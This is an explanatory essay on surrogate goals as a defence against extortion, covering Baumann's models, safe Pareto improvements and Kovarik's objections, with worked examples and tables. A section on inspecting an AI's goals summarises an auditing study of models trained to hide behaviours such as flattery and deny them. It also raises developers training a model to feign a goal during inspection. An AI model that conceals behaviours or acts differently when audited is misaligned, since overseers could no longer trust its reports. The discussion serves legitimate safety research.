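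A surrogate goal may be unable to reproduce some effects of a threat. Baumann (2018), in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, imagines someone in a fist fight who claims to dread a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. Unlike a tap, a punch can end the fight by knocking him unconscious. To reproduce that effect, he would have to stop fighting whenever his opponent tapped him, and he would then lose fights that he might have won. Killing Alice would similarly remove a witness or a competitor. If Bob values that, he may prefer to threaten her life even if a threat involving the sphere would be easier to carry out.

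Baumann hopes that future AI systems will work out these details themselves, or that surrogates will still work if the details are slightly wrong. He also thinks threateners could conceivably explain to their targets how to adopt a surrogate, in return for a surrogate that slightly favours the threatener. Bob might well accept such a deal if it spared him the risk of a murder charge.

### Alice's relatives

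Alice's relatives don't want her to die either, so Bob can put pressure on the whole family by threatening to kill her. If each relative adopts a different surrogate, so that her mother dreads a gold cube and her brother a silver cone, a threat to make the platinum sphere affects only Alice. To pressure all of them, Bob would have to threaten to make all three objects, and he may find it easier to threaten Alice's life again.

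Bob won't always want to threaten a whole group at once. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that each member of a group has an incentive to refuse and hope that the others pay. Each member also has less reason to pay if the threatener might carry out the threat because someone else refused. A group that coordinates well can retaliate together. If Bob prefers separate targets for these reasons, he may also prefer separate surrogates.

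If everyone instead dreads the same sphere equally, a different problem arises. A distant cousin who hardly knows Alice would never have paid much to save her life. If he dreads the sphere as much as she does, he will start paying in response to threats that would previously have affected only her. Baumann concludes that people whose goals partly overlap should have surrogates that overlap to the same extent.

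He expresses this as an isometric mapping, a rule that preserves distances. If d measures how far apart two goals are and f assigns a surrogate to each goal, then for any two original goals g and h,

d(f(g), f(h)) = d(g, h).

Identical goals then get identical surrogates, and goals that are far apart get surrogates that are equally far apart. Baumann doesn't say how to measure the distance between goals. For Alice's family, the simplest version would assign one object to each harm rather than to each person. The sphere would stand for Alice's death and the cone for her brother's, and every relative would dread each object as much as the death it stands for. Threatening to make the sphere would then put the same pressure on the same people as threatening to kill Alice. The two threats would still have to be equally burdensome for Bob, and preserving the distances between goals doesn't ensure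 that.

The choice of surrogates is arbitrary, which makes it hard to agree on them. Agents can use long random numbers to pick different surrogates, but to pick the same one they have to communicate or find a Schelling point, an option that each expects the others to choose. An agreement may also fail because individuals can gain by leaving it. Baumann suggests that an agent with an unusual surrogate might attract fewer threats and so waste fewer resources responding to them.

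Suppose ten relatives would each pay 10 to save Alice, and all of them have adopted the sphere. Threatening Alice's life costs Bob 60 on average and threatening to make the sphere costs him 35, so he earns 40 from the death threat and 65 from the sphere. One relative then switches to a private surrogate, which isn't worth threatening for only 10. She saves 10, and Bob still earns 55 from the sphere. If a second relative switches, he earns 45. If a third switches, he earns 35, which is less than the 40 he would earn from threatening Alice's life, so all ten relatives face the original threat again.

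The family can make two departures only because threatening the sphere is so much easier for Bob than threatening Alice's life. If the two threats were nearly equally easy for him, as neutrality requires, he would go back to threatening her life after the first departure. A surrogate that suited Bob better would allow more departures, but it would also make extortion more profitable.

Agents might also depart from the mapping to adopt a surrogate goal that many others share. Baumann points out that those who share it may be powerful enough to prohibit threats against it. For instance, if several governments dreaded the platinum sphere, they could outlaw making it and punish anyone who did. This would help Alice only if they deterred threats to her life just as strongly. Otherwise, Bob would have a new reason to threaten her life instead of the sphere.

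In 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues still list third-party involvement as an open problem. A threat by one agent against another may involve a third agent, but a simple surrogate threat wouldn't affect that agent. It's then unclear how the target should respond to the surrogate threat, because nobody has worked out which original threat it corresponds to.

### A surrogate that Alice would want Bob to violate

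Baumann also considers a surrogate whose violation would be good by Alice's original goals. She could choose to dread an outcome she would otherwise consider close to ideal, such as Bob paying for her medical care for life. Bob would then threaten to pay for it unless she gave him money. If she refused and he carried out the threat, she would be far better off. Baumann calls this "turning threats into trade".

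If this kind of surrogate goal were always active, it would interfere badly with Alice's other goals, because she would avoid the things she most wants. Baumann thinks a version that stays dormant until triggered might solve the problem, though he calls the whole idea particularly brittle. The trigger would have to be very reliable, since a false alarm would make Alice dread a generous offer.

Carrying out the surrogate threat would also have to take Bob about as many resources as carrying out the original. Harming someone usually takes far fewer resources than giving them an almost ideal life, so Bob would have little reason to prefer the surrogate threat. If he could provide such a life as easily as he could carry out a death threat, Alice would do better to pay him to provide it. She would also have a new reason to resist extortion. Until a threat activates the surrogate goal, she has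 only her original goals, and by those goals she would like Bob to make the surrogate threat and carry it out. She might therefore arrange in advance to refuse his demands, and Bob would return to the original threat if he found out.

A commenter on Baumann's post suggests a version that interferes less with the agent's usual goals. The agent would consider a wonderful world terrible if it had a 42.82 cm sphere nearby, but wouldn't mind a sphere anywhere else. It could pursue a wonderful world as usual, as long as it kept spheres away. To carry out a threat, Bob would have to create a wonderful world and add a sphere.

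The commenter finds the idea amusing and possibly worthwhile in the long run, but only for an AI system advanced enough to think of it on its own. Like Yudkowsky, the commenter would keep that much knowledge of human values out of early systems. For an AI that performs limited tasks, the commenter suggests a smaller version, in which the AI's worst outcome is completing its task exactly as intended but with a sphere nearby.

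### A surrogate that Alice has not worked out yet

Because a good surrogate is hard to specify, Baumann suggests that Alice could describe it indirectly. She would care about whichever surrogate she would choose if she could work out and implement all the details. This follows indirect normativity, in which someone defines their values by a description, such as whatever they would care about after a century of reflection. *Research priorities for preventing threats* asks whether researchers could "pass the buck" to advanced AI in this way.

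Bob can't threaten a goal if he doesn't know what it is, so he may threaten Alice's life instead. The indirect surrogate works only if he can identify it too, or expects to be able to later. He could threaten to violate the surrogate once they have both worked out what it is, but this makes his threat less convincing. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes, it is hard to show commitment to a threat that one can carry out only in the distant future. Baumann speculates that the ideal surrogate might make up for this by being more threatener-friendly in other ways.

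Alice also can't be sure what her better-informed self would choose. That self might prefer a commitment never to pay over any surrogate, and then the description would refer to nothing. If Alice and Bob disagreed about what the surrogate was, he might make something she didn't dread. Oesterheld and colleagues avoided these difficulties by telling their agents exactly what the surrogate was.

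## Belief, uncertainty and the price of deflection, 2018 to 2019

Bob chooses his threats based on what he believes Alice cares about, so a surrogate goal protects her only if he believes she has it. Baumann pointed this out in his first post. Combining what Alice really wants with what Bob believes she wants gives four cases.

| | Bob believes in the surrogate | Bob doesn't believe in it |
|---|---|---|
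| Alice really dreads the sphere | He threatens to make the sphere, and she responds as she would to a death threat | He threatens her life, and she responds as she always did |
| Alice is pretending | He threatens to make the sphere, and she can safely refuse | He threatens her life, and she responds as she always did |

### Pretence and disbelief

Judged by her original goals, Alice does best if she pretends to have the surrogate goal and Bob believes her. In the earlier example with two kinds of threatener, the target lost 27.5 on average without a surrogate, and 15 when it treated threats about the paper like real ones. If it only pretended to care about the paper and everyone believed it, it would refuse every demand and lose nothing. Baumann asks whether pretending might therefore be better than really changing goals, and answers that Bob may see through the pretence and threaten Alice's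 life after all.

Pretenders also make things worse for people whose surrogates are real. Suppose Bob demands 30 from each target. A death threat works on everyone, but he counts the legal risk as a loss of 3, so he nets 27. A sphere threat carries no legal risk but works only on people who really dread spheres, so he switches to it only if more than 90% of his targets are sincere. If more than 10% are pretending, he makes death threats against everyone, including the sincere targets.

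A bigger discount would let Bob tolerate more doubt, but it would also make extortion more profitable. With a strictly neutral surrogate, the slightest doubt would make the threatener return to the original threat. Oesterheld and colleagues, who use a surrogate of this kind, note that the threatener has to trust that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal, and that even then it has no reason to prefer one threat to the other.

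Bob can also make the opposite mistake and take Alice's sincere surrogate goal for a ruse, in which case he threatens her life. She then gains nothing from the surrogate, but she is no worse off than if she had never adopted it. One might worry that someone who has changed her goals no longer responds sensibly to such a threat, but Baumann argues that Alice has only added a goal, so she still cares about her life and reacts as before. She would be worse off if she had replaced part of her old goal, or if she had spent a lot of money trying to convince him.

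Once Alice dreads the sphere, she also has a reason to hide her dread, since people who know about it might threaten to make a sphere. Baumann considers this a strong incentive and suggests that she announce the change before she makes it, while she still wants Bob to know. But as with deleting Yudkowsky's decoy, the incentive is strong only if Alice dreads the sphere more than death. If she dreads both equally and the surrogate attracts no extra threats, she has little reason to hide her dread.

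An early announcement is weak evidence by itself. Before the change, Alice benefits if Bob believes her whether or not she goes through with it, so a pretender would announce the same thing. The announcement is useful mainly because it lets Bob watch her make the change, if the change is observable. The designers of an AI system can build in the surrogate goal from the start and publish it themselves. They still judge outcomes by the original goals, so they want threateners to know about it.

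### What behaviour can show

People mostly work out what others value by watching what they do. Alice sees doctors, wears a seat belt and keeps away from cliffs, so Bob can be confident that she wants to live. He has no such evidence that she cares about the sphere. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes this as a conflict between credibility and non-interference. If behaviour is the main evidence about values, an agent can't expect others to believe in a surrogate goal that never affects its behaviour. Threateners will believe in the original goal but not the surrogate, so they will threaten the original.

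Watching Alice for longer won't reveal whether she has a surrogate goal if that goal perfectly meets the non-interference requirement, because she would behave the same in daily life without it. The dormant version is even harder to confirm, because Alice stays calm when she walks past a platinum sphere in a gallery.

Alice could try to show that her surrogate goal is sincere by spending money on it, for instance by paying people to watch the foundries. Baumann mentions this option and points out that it trades the benefit of the surrogate against the waste. The trade looks poor when pretenders can spend money too. In the example with two kinds of threatener, a sincere target gains 12.5 if others believe it, because its average loss falls from 27.5 to 15. A pretender gains 27.5, because its loss falls to zero, so it would be willing to spend up to that amount to be believed. To prove its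 sincerity, the sincere target would have to waste more than 27.5, which is over twice what the surrogate saves.

A well-designed surrogate goal is visible only in how Alice reacts when someone threatens it. If she once paid 30 to stop a sphere, later threateners have good reason to believe that she cares about spheres. But the first person to threaten the surrogate takes the risk that she will refuse. Someone who only pretends to have the goal could also pay once or twice to build a reputation, although each payment reduces what they hoped to save.

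Most threateners also know little about any particular target. In Baumann's example of a fist fight, the opponent expects a punch in the face to work because everyone minds being punched. He has met nobody else who dreads a tap on the chest even more, so he may doubt a target who claims to. Baumann concludes that one person usually can't introduce a surrogate goal under such conditions. A large part of the population would have to adopt it and react accordingly, which is hard to coordinate. He suggests this may partly explain why surrogate goals are so rare in practice.

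AI developers may find it easier than individual people to make a surrogate goal credible, since they can give the same goal to every copy of a model. A threatener who has dealt with one copy then has evidence about all of them. A commenter on Baumann's post suggested that the AI might have to learn the goal from faked human preferences, unless the designers could find a representation inside the AI that people understand and use it to define the goal.

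### Inspecting an agent's goals

Baumann proposes resolving the dilemma with evidence other than behaviour. In 2017 he suggested that a threatener might run a faithful simulation of the target. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests that designers could build advanced AI systems whose goals, including surrogate goals, are transparent to everyone. Bob could then inspect the goal directly, and Alice wouldn't have to waste money on platinum.

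Economists have studied a similar problem in delegation, where someone who bargains through an agent can gain by giving the agent goals different from their own, but normally only if the other side can see those goals. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations where delegation helps even though nobody can observe it. Whether it helps depends on whether the agent gets incentives or instructions, whether the interaction might be repeated, and how likely the other side is to find out about the arrangement. The threatener must still believe that the target has the surrogate goal, but these results mean that a surrogate goal might work even if the threatener only sometimes manages to inspect the target.

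Verification is easiest when the agent is a short program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) covers games in which language models write programs to play on their behalf. Both sides exchange code before play, and each program receives the other's source code as input. The models wrote programs that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. In such a game, a surrogate goal could be a single line that the opponent could read and that treats a threat to burn money like a threat to run hostile advertisements.

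The goals of a language model that makes the decisions itself are much harder to read, because they are spread over billions of numerical weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model but can't look up its goals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator can find out what another model has been trained to do. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model using various tools, some of which read the model's internal workings, and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

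The investigator made at least one correct guess in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It did so in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the more effective training against confessing. Tools that read the model's internals did worse overall than tools that only prompted it in cleverer ways. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour arose less directly.

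Bob's task is easier than the investigator's in one respect, because the target's developers tell him which goal to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. But Bob also has to rule out that the developers trained the model to act during inspections as if it dreaded burned money, and to refuse when someone actually makes the threat. That would be a hidden behaviour like the ones in *AuditBench*, and the developers would have strong reasons to hide it well.

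A confession wouldn't prove that the surrogate goal is real either. One of the tools alters a model's internal activity to push it towards honesty, and models altered this way often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. Bob could easily mistake a false admission like this for evidence of a real surrogate goal.

Newer methods may help. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading and writing, into ordinary text. One module describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards both when the reconstruction is close. A threatener could use something like this to see whether a model's reasoning about burned money resembles its reasoning about real harm. But the threatener would still be relying on one model's account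 of another, and would need access to internals that most developers keep secret. In his 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni still asks whether an AI's counterparts could simply verify that it has a surrogate goal.

Complete transparency would also show Bob how much Alice stands to lose. In the earlier example, a threatener with a 0.25 chance of carrying out its threat didn't know whether the target could lose 200 or 100, so it demanded 49 and earned 29.4 on average. If it knew, it would demand 49 from targets who could lose 200 and 24 from those who could lose 100, and would earn 39 on average. This more efficient extortion would also prevent the harm that the surrogate goal is meant to deflect, because every target would pay and the threatener would have no refused threats to carry out.

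Alice would prefer to prove that she dreads the sphere as much as death without revealing how much she dreads either. Game theorists have started to model agents that are partly transparent in this way. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces full access to the other side's program with a belief that depends on the program but may not be enough to identify it. The paper applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a version for threats and surrogates would show how much of Alice's program Bob needs to see.

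### Costs that only the threatener knows

Even if Bob can verify the surrogate perfectly, Alice doesn't know which threat suits him better. He may have a cousin at a platinum refinery, or he may already be wanted for murder and have little to lose by committing another. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the surrogate can look like the better target given what Alice knows, but Bob will threaten her life if his own information favors that. Alice has private information too, since she knows better than he does how bad the harm would be compared with paying. If neither had private information, an infinitesimal discount would be enough to make the surrogate the better target.

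In the first of two short papers dated 3 December 2019, Baumann works out how much Alice, the target, has to give up because the threatener has private information. He starts from the two-step game, in which the threatener carries out a refused threat if its private payoff θ from doing so is zero or more. He now uses two such payoffs, θO for harming the original goal and θS for violating the surrogate, and only the threatener knows their values. Judged by her original goals, Alice loses T if the threatener carries out a threat against the original goal and nothing if it carries out one against the surrogate.

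The threatener picks the surrogate when θS is greater than θO. If p is the probability that it carries out its threat, the surrogate improves the target's expected payoff by

p × T × P(θS > θO).

The surrogate also costs the target something, because a threat that is easier to carry out supports a higher demand. To calculate how much higher, Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for predicting what two parties will agree on. Each party compares a deal with what it would get if they failed to agree, and the rule picks the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. He assumes that failure would give the target −αT and the threatener −αC, where C is the cost of carrying out the threat and α, between 0 and 1, is how credible the threat is. A payment of R then leaves the target αT − R better off than no deal, and the threatener αC + R better off. The product is largest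 when these are equal, which gives

R = α(T − C)/2.

With T = 100, C = 20 and α = 0.5, the target pays 20. If the threatener switches to a surrogate that costs it only 10 to violate, the target pays 22.5. In general, the payment rises by half of α times the threatener's saving, θS − θO. If there is no saving, the threatener ignores the surrogate and the payment stays the same. The expected loss is therefore

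(α/2) × E[(θS − θO)⁺],

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero, and E stands for the average.

The two halves of this calculation are not fully consistent. The gain comes from a game in which some targets refuse and suffer for it, whereas under the Nash solution the parties always reach a deal. Baumann calls the choice of the no-deal outcome debatable and says he is mainly interested in the general shape of the trade-off.

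### The normal example

Baumann illustrates the trade-off with payoffs that follow bell curves. θO has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and θS has the same spread but a mean of μ. The target chooses μ when it designs its surrogate, and a higher μ makes the surrogate more attractive to threaten. Their difference then has a mean of μ and a variance of 2, which gives

P(θS > θO) = Φ(μ/√2)

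E[(θS − θO)⁺] = μ × Φ(μ/√2) + e^(−μ²/4)/√π,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to p = 0.25 and α = 0.5, for a small and a large possible harm.

| μ | Chance of deflection | Loss term, E[(θS − θO)⁺] | Net benefit if T = 2 | Net benefit if T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 12.4 |
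| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | −0.05 | 22.5 |

Moving from μ = 1 to μ = 2 adds 16 percentage points to the chance of deflection and raises the loss term by 0.85. When the harm is only twice the spread of the threatener's private payoffs, the move isn't worthwhile, and a surrogate with μ = 2 is worse than none. When the harm is a hundred times the spread, the added loss hardly matters. This favours using surrogates against the extreme threats that made people interested in the idea. Baumann concludes that no surrogate can combine a high chance of deflection with an arbitrarily small loss, but that avoiding very bad outcomes may well justify the loss.

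He adds that for some values of T, p and α, no surrogate may be worth adopting, however friendly or unfriendly it is to threateners, but this isn't quite right for his own example. Dividing the loss term by the chance of deflection gives the threatener's average saving when it switches. This is 2.2 at μ = 2, 0.8 at μ = −1 and 0.5 at μ = −3, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as μ falls. A sufficiently unattractive surrogate therefore always brings a small net benefit, although at μ = −3 it deflects fewer than one threat in fifty. A surrogate could be worthless at every μ only if it had some drawback that the formulas leave out, such as the effort of convincing threateners that it is real.

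The example also treats θO and θS as independent, so a threatener who finds murder easy is no more likely than anyone else to find platinum spheres easy. In 2017 Baumann advised tying the surrogate closely to the original goal, which reduces the loss in this model. If the two payoffs had a correlation of 0.99, a 0.92 chance of deflection would require μ = 0.2 instead of 2, and the loss term would fall to a tenth of its size. Oesterheld and colleagues aim for a close link of this kind with their rule of burning as much money as the original threat would have cost.

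### A threatener with two targets

Baumann's formula for the gain uses the same p whether or not the target has a surrogate goal. But a threatener carries out a refused threat only if doing so has a payoff of zero or more, and a surrogate goal gives it a second chance of finding a threat that meets this condition. A short calculation, which isn't in Baumann's paper, shows how much this matters for a target that always refuses.

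When μ = 0, the threatener carries out its threat half the time without a surrogate. With a surrogate, it holds back only if both payoffs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. It therefore carries out 0.75 of its threats, half of them against the original goal, so real harm falls from 0.5 to 0.375. If p had stayed at 0.5 and half of all threats had moved to the surrogate, real harm would have fallen to 0.25.

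The assumption that θO has a mean of 0 also matters, because it affects how often the threatener goes ahead. Baumann thinks θO would usually be negative, since carrying out threats tends to leave the threatener worse off, but sets its mean to 0 on the ground that nothing depends on it. That is true of the difference between θS and θO.

| Mean of θO | Mean of θS | Real harm without a surrogate | With a surrogate, if p stayed fixed | With a surrogate, letting p change |
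|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the third row, where carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off on average and the surrogate has no advantage, adopting the surrogate prevents almost no harm. The few threateners who would really kill Alice have an unusually high θO, and their θS is rarely even higher. Most of those who switch to the sphere were bluffing. A surrogate has to be clearly easier to threaten before it attracts the threateners who would carry out their threats. Even in the last row, it prevents only about two thirds of the harm, compared with 92% under the formula with a fixed p.

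A surrogate can also hurt a target that doesn't always refuse. Suppose T = 100, the demand is 60 and both means are 0. Without a surrogate, the chance of execution is 0.5, so the target refuses and loses 50 on average. With one, the chance is 0.75 whichever goal is threatened, so a target that cares equally about both goals pays 60. By its original goals, it loses 10 more than it would have without the surrogate, and it would have lost only 37.5 by refusing. So even a surrogate that is as hard to threaten on average as the original goal is threatener-friendly, because the threatener can choose whichever threat suits it better at the time.

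### A threatener who is unsure about the target

The second paper of the same date, *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019), puts the uncertainty on the threatener's side. It gives each goal a "vulnerability", a single number that combines factors such as how much the target cares about the goal, the resources needed to attack it, and how third parties would react. The threatener can only estimate these numbers. It probably knows a good deal about how much people want to stay alive but very little about how much Alice minds platinum spheres. Both sides know how uncertain the estimates are.

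U(x) is the threatener's utility from threatening a goal of vulnerability x. The threatener targets the surrogate if the average of U is higher for it than for the original goal. If U is linear, only the average vulnerabilities matter, and the surrogate's average needs to be only slightly higher. Otherwise, the spread of the vulnerabilities also matters.

Suppose the original goal has a vulnerability of 1, and the surrogate's is either ¼ or 4 with equal probability, which averages just over 2. A threatener with U(x) = 1 − 1/x gets 0 from threatening the original. From threatening the surrogate it gets either −3 or 0.75, an average of about −1.1, so it threatens the original. This threatener loses more if the target cares little about the surrogate than it gains if the target cares a lot. An extortionist who would look foolish after one failed threat might reason this way. A threatener with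 U(x) = x² gets 1 from the original and an average of about 8 from the surrogate, so it threatens the surrogate.

Baumann works this out for lognormal estimates, which are a natural choice if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Write μs and σs for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the surrogate's vulnerability, and μi and σi for the original's. With U(x) = 1 − 1/x, the threatener chooses the surrogate if

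μs − σs²/2 > μi − σi²/2.

If σs is 1.5 and σi is 0.2, the threatener thinks there are about two chances in three that its estimate is within a factor of 4.5 for the surrogate, and about the same chance that it is within a factor of 1.2 for the original. The surrogate's μs then has to exceed μi by (2.25 − 0.04)/2 = 1.105, so its median vulnerability has to be e^1.105, or about three, times the original's. Its average vulnerability has to be about nine times the original's, because a wide lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. Baumann writes that this would be a severe loss of bargaining power for the target, if it is possible at all.

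With a smaller spread, the surrogate's median would not need to exceed the original's by as much. If inspection brought σs down from 1.5 to 0.5, a median 11% higher would be enough. Baumann expects targets to be able to change mainly μs, since the spread describes the threatener's own estimate. Methods for verifying an AI system's goals would give targets some control over σs too.

For a threatener with U(x) = xᵃ, the condition is

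μs + aσs²/2 > μi + aσi²/2,

and the spread now counts in the surrogate's favour. The table shows how vulnerable the surrogate has to be, compared with the original, for different threateners and the same two spreads.

| Threatener's utility | Required median, relative to the original | Required average, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/x | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| √x | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| x | 0.33 | 1.0 |
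| x² | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Uncertainty helps the target when U is convex, meaning that each extra unit of vulnerability is worth more to the threatener than the one before. A threatener with U(x) = x² will choose the surrogate even if it is only a third as vulnerable on average, because there is a small chance that Alice would give up almost anything to prevent a sphere. Someone who needs one enormous payment and has no use for small ones might have such preferences. Alice could then deflect the threats with a surrogate that she cares about less than her life.

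The target would need to know which kind of threatener she faced. A surrogate just strong enough to attract the gambler would not attract the cautious extortionist, and one strong enough for the extortionist would make her more vulnerable to the gambler than necessary. Baumann doesn't claim to know which utility functions are common, and he isn't sure that real situations involve such strong trade-offs. He also leaves out how much each increase in vulnerability would hurt the target, which would determine whether a threefold increase was worth accepting.

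## Whether the target would begin to resist more: the dispute from 2021 onward

Baumann's 2019 models address which threat Bob would choose. They assume that Alice responds to a sphere threat just as she would have responded to a death threat if nobody had thought of surrogate goals. Since 2021, the main dispute has been over that assumption. Once Bob has switched to sphere threats, Alice can refuse him without harming her original goals. She therefore has a reason to resist more, and Bob has a reason to expect this and keep threatening her life.

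### The Demand Game

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to situations in which several players leave a decision to representatives, who may be people or AI systems. The players trust their representatives' judgement. They tell them to play a less harmful game the way they would have played the real one, rather than telling them what to choose. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and Oesterheld and Conitzer call this kind "safe" because that holds however the representatives would have played.

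In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament appoints a commission, which chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Raising an army is always better, because a country with an army gets 5 against a country without one, which gets −5, so both commissions raise one. The table shows the countries' payoffs once both have armies, with Aliceland's first.

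| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. If neither country had an army, the payoffs would be the same, except that if both demanded the desert, each would get 1 instead of fighting a war.

The parliaments can therefore tell their commissions to send only a political leader, and reward them as if two unarmed demands were as bad as a war. The commissions' payoffs then match those in the table, so they should choose as they would have chosen with armies. Whenever they would have started a war, two leaders argue in the desert instead, and each country gets 1 rather than −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as before.

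Suppose each commission would demand the desert with probability 1/4, which is the only equilibrium in which both behave alike. War would break out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments can agree to the new instructions without estimating these probabilities or payoffs. An ordinary compromise is harder to reach. If each parliament expects the other country to back down, each expects to get 2, and both will reject a coin toss for the desert because the toss is worth only 1 to each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe the same obstacle in the game of Chicken, where each player may expect the other to swerve.

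The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option if another one is better whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld still rely on both assumptions.

If Aliceland disarmed and Bobbesia didn't, Bobbesia's army would take the desert, so each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament has given the matching one. A surrogate goal needs no such agreement, because Alice keeps all her defences when she starts to dread the sphere. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an improvement "unilateral" if only one player's representative gets new options or goals.

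The commissions have no reason to behave differently in the disarmed game, but the parliaments would like them to. An unarmed demand is worth 2 in the countries' real payoffs if the other side refrains and 1 if it also demands, while refraining is worth 1 and 0 in the same two cases. Demanding the desert is therefore worth 1 more than refraining whatever the other country does, so each parliament would prefer a commission that always demanded it. In the journal version of their paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives have no conflicting incentives of their own, but this doesn't remove the temptation for the parliaments that choose them.

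### The caravan and the bandits

Vojta Kovarik made this temptation the main objection to the whole approach in a 2021 report that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among work on surrogate goals. The two assumptions ensure that a representative plays the substitute game as it would play the real one, but not that it would have played the real game the same way if safe Pareto improvements had never existed.

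Kovarik uses a fairy to illustrate what would be needed. The players have already sent out their representatives and can no longer influence them. A fairy whom nobody suspected of existing then offers a contract that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. Everyone can safely sign, because nobody could have prepared for the offer. If the players know about the fairy beforehand, they may choose different representatives.

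In Kovarik's main example, a merchant sends a caravan through a forest where bandits live. The caravan's goods will earn 10, and food costs each side 1. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, they forage instead of buying food, so the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get 0. If they ambush the caravan with weapons and it gives in, the commotion ruins goods worth 2. The two sides split the remaining 8 and get 3 each after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides, who get −2 each. Kovarik assumes that bandits normally attack and caravans normally give in.

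Suppose the bandits now come unarmed, and the caravan responds to an unarmed demand as it would to an armed one. If it gives in, no goods are lost and each side gets 4. If it resists, the merchant gets 9 and the bandits get −1, because they have paid for food and taken nothing. In each case, both sides do better than they would have if the bandits had come armed, so this is a safe Pareto improvement as long as the caravan's behaviour stays the same.

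But the merchant decides how the caravan behaves, and the bandit leader decides whether the bandits bring weapons. The merchant's payoff comes first in the table.

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant tells the caravan to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Merchant tells the caravan to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandit leader does better without weapons whatever the merchant decides. The merchant can foresee this and tells the caravan to resist, because resisting gives the merchant 9 rather than 4. This is the only equilibrium. The bandits now get −1 instead of 3, so the arrangement has become what Baumann calls threatener-hostile.

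Kovarik then lets the bandits quit and become farmers, which is worth 1 to them. They quit, and the merchant gets 9. This outcome looks desirable because the forest is better off without bandits, so Kovarik replaces them with rangers, who keep the forest clear of monsters and demand a share of the goods in return. If the rangers quit, a merchant who still uses the route loses 1. The rangers quit anyway and the merchant stops trading, so the merchant gets 0 and the rangers get 1, instead of 3 each.

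Bandits may also keep their weapons. If the merchant can see or predict whether they will come armed, the caravan gives in to armed bandits, who get 3, and resists unarmed ones, who get −1. The bandits therefore stay armed, and the arrangement changes nothing. If the same parties meet repeatedly, there are also equilibria in which the bandits come unarmed and the caravan gives in, but the bandits must be ready to bring their weapons back if the merchant starts resisting.

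### How many threats have to move

Merchants who deal with many groups of bandits may meet both kinds. If a share ε of the bandits is armed, resisting is worth 9(1 − ε) − 2ε on average and giving in is worth 4(1 − ε) + 3ε. Resisting is better when

9 − 11ε > 4 − ε, or equivalently ε < 1/2.

So the merchant gains by resisting as long as fewer than half the bandits are armed.

| Share of bandits who are armed | Average from resisting | Average from giving in |
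|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |

When a quarter of the bandits are armed, a caravan that always resists gets into an armed fight on one trip in four. Before the arrangement existed, caravans always gave in and nobody fought. Kovarik left open whether a safe Pareto improvement could cause threats to be carried out. In this example it can, if some bandits haven't heard of the arrangement or don't trust it.

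The change can come much earlier in the threat game. In the example with two kinds of threatener, the target refuses the kind that carries out 25% of refused threats and pays the more serious kind, which carries out 35%. Now suppose the target treats surrogate and original threats alike, and someone who cares only about the original goal chooses its policy. If more than one in seven of the more serious threateners switch to the surrogate, the average loss to the original goal from refusing them falls below the 30 they demand, so the target should refuse everyone.

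Without a surrogate, 12.5% of all threats end in real harm. If a fifth of each kind of threatener switch to threatening the surrogate and the target refuses everyone, the figure rises to 24%. It falls below 12.5% only when more than 58% have switched. A surrogate that attracts only some threats could therefore do more harm than good, even though it never leaves a target worse off if the target's policy stays fixed.

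This change of policy can happen without anyone planning it. Kovarik describes people who adopt safe Pareto improvements for all their representatives and later, perhaps without noticing, start to favour the ones that bargain more aggressively, because conflicts have become less harmful. Selection can have the same effect if people copy whatever has worked well. In a population of merchants and bandits, bandits who come unarmed do better and become common. Caravans that resist then do better, and finally the bandits who quit do best.

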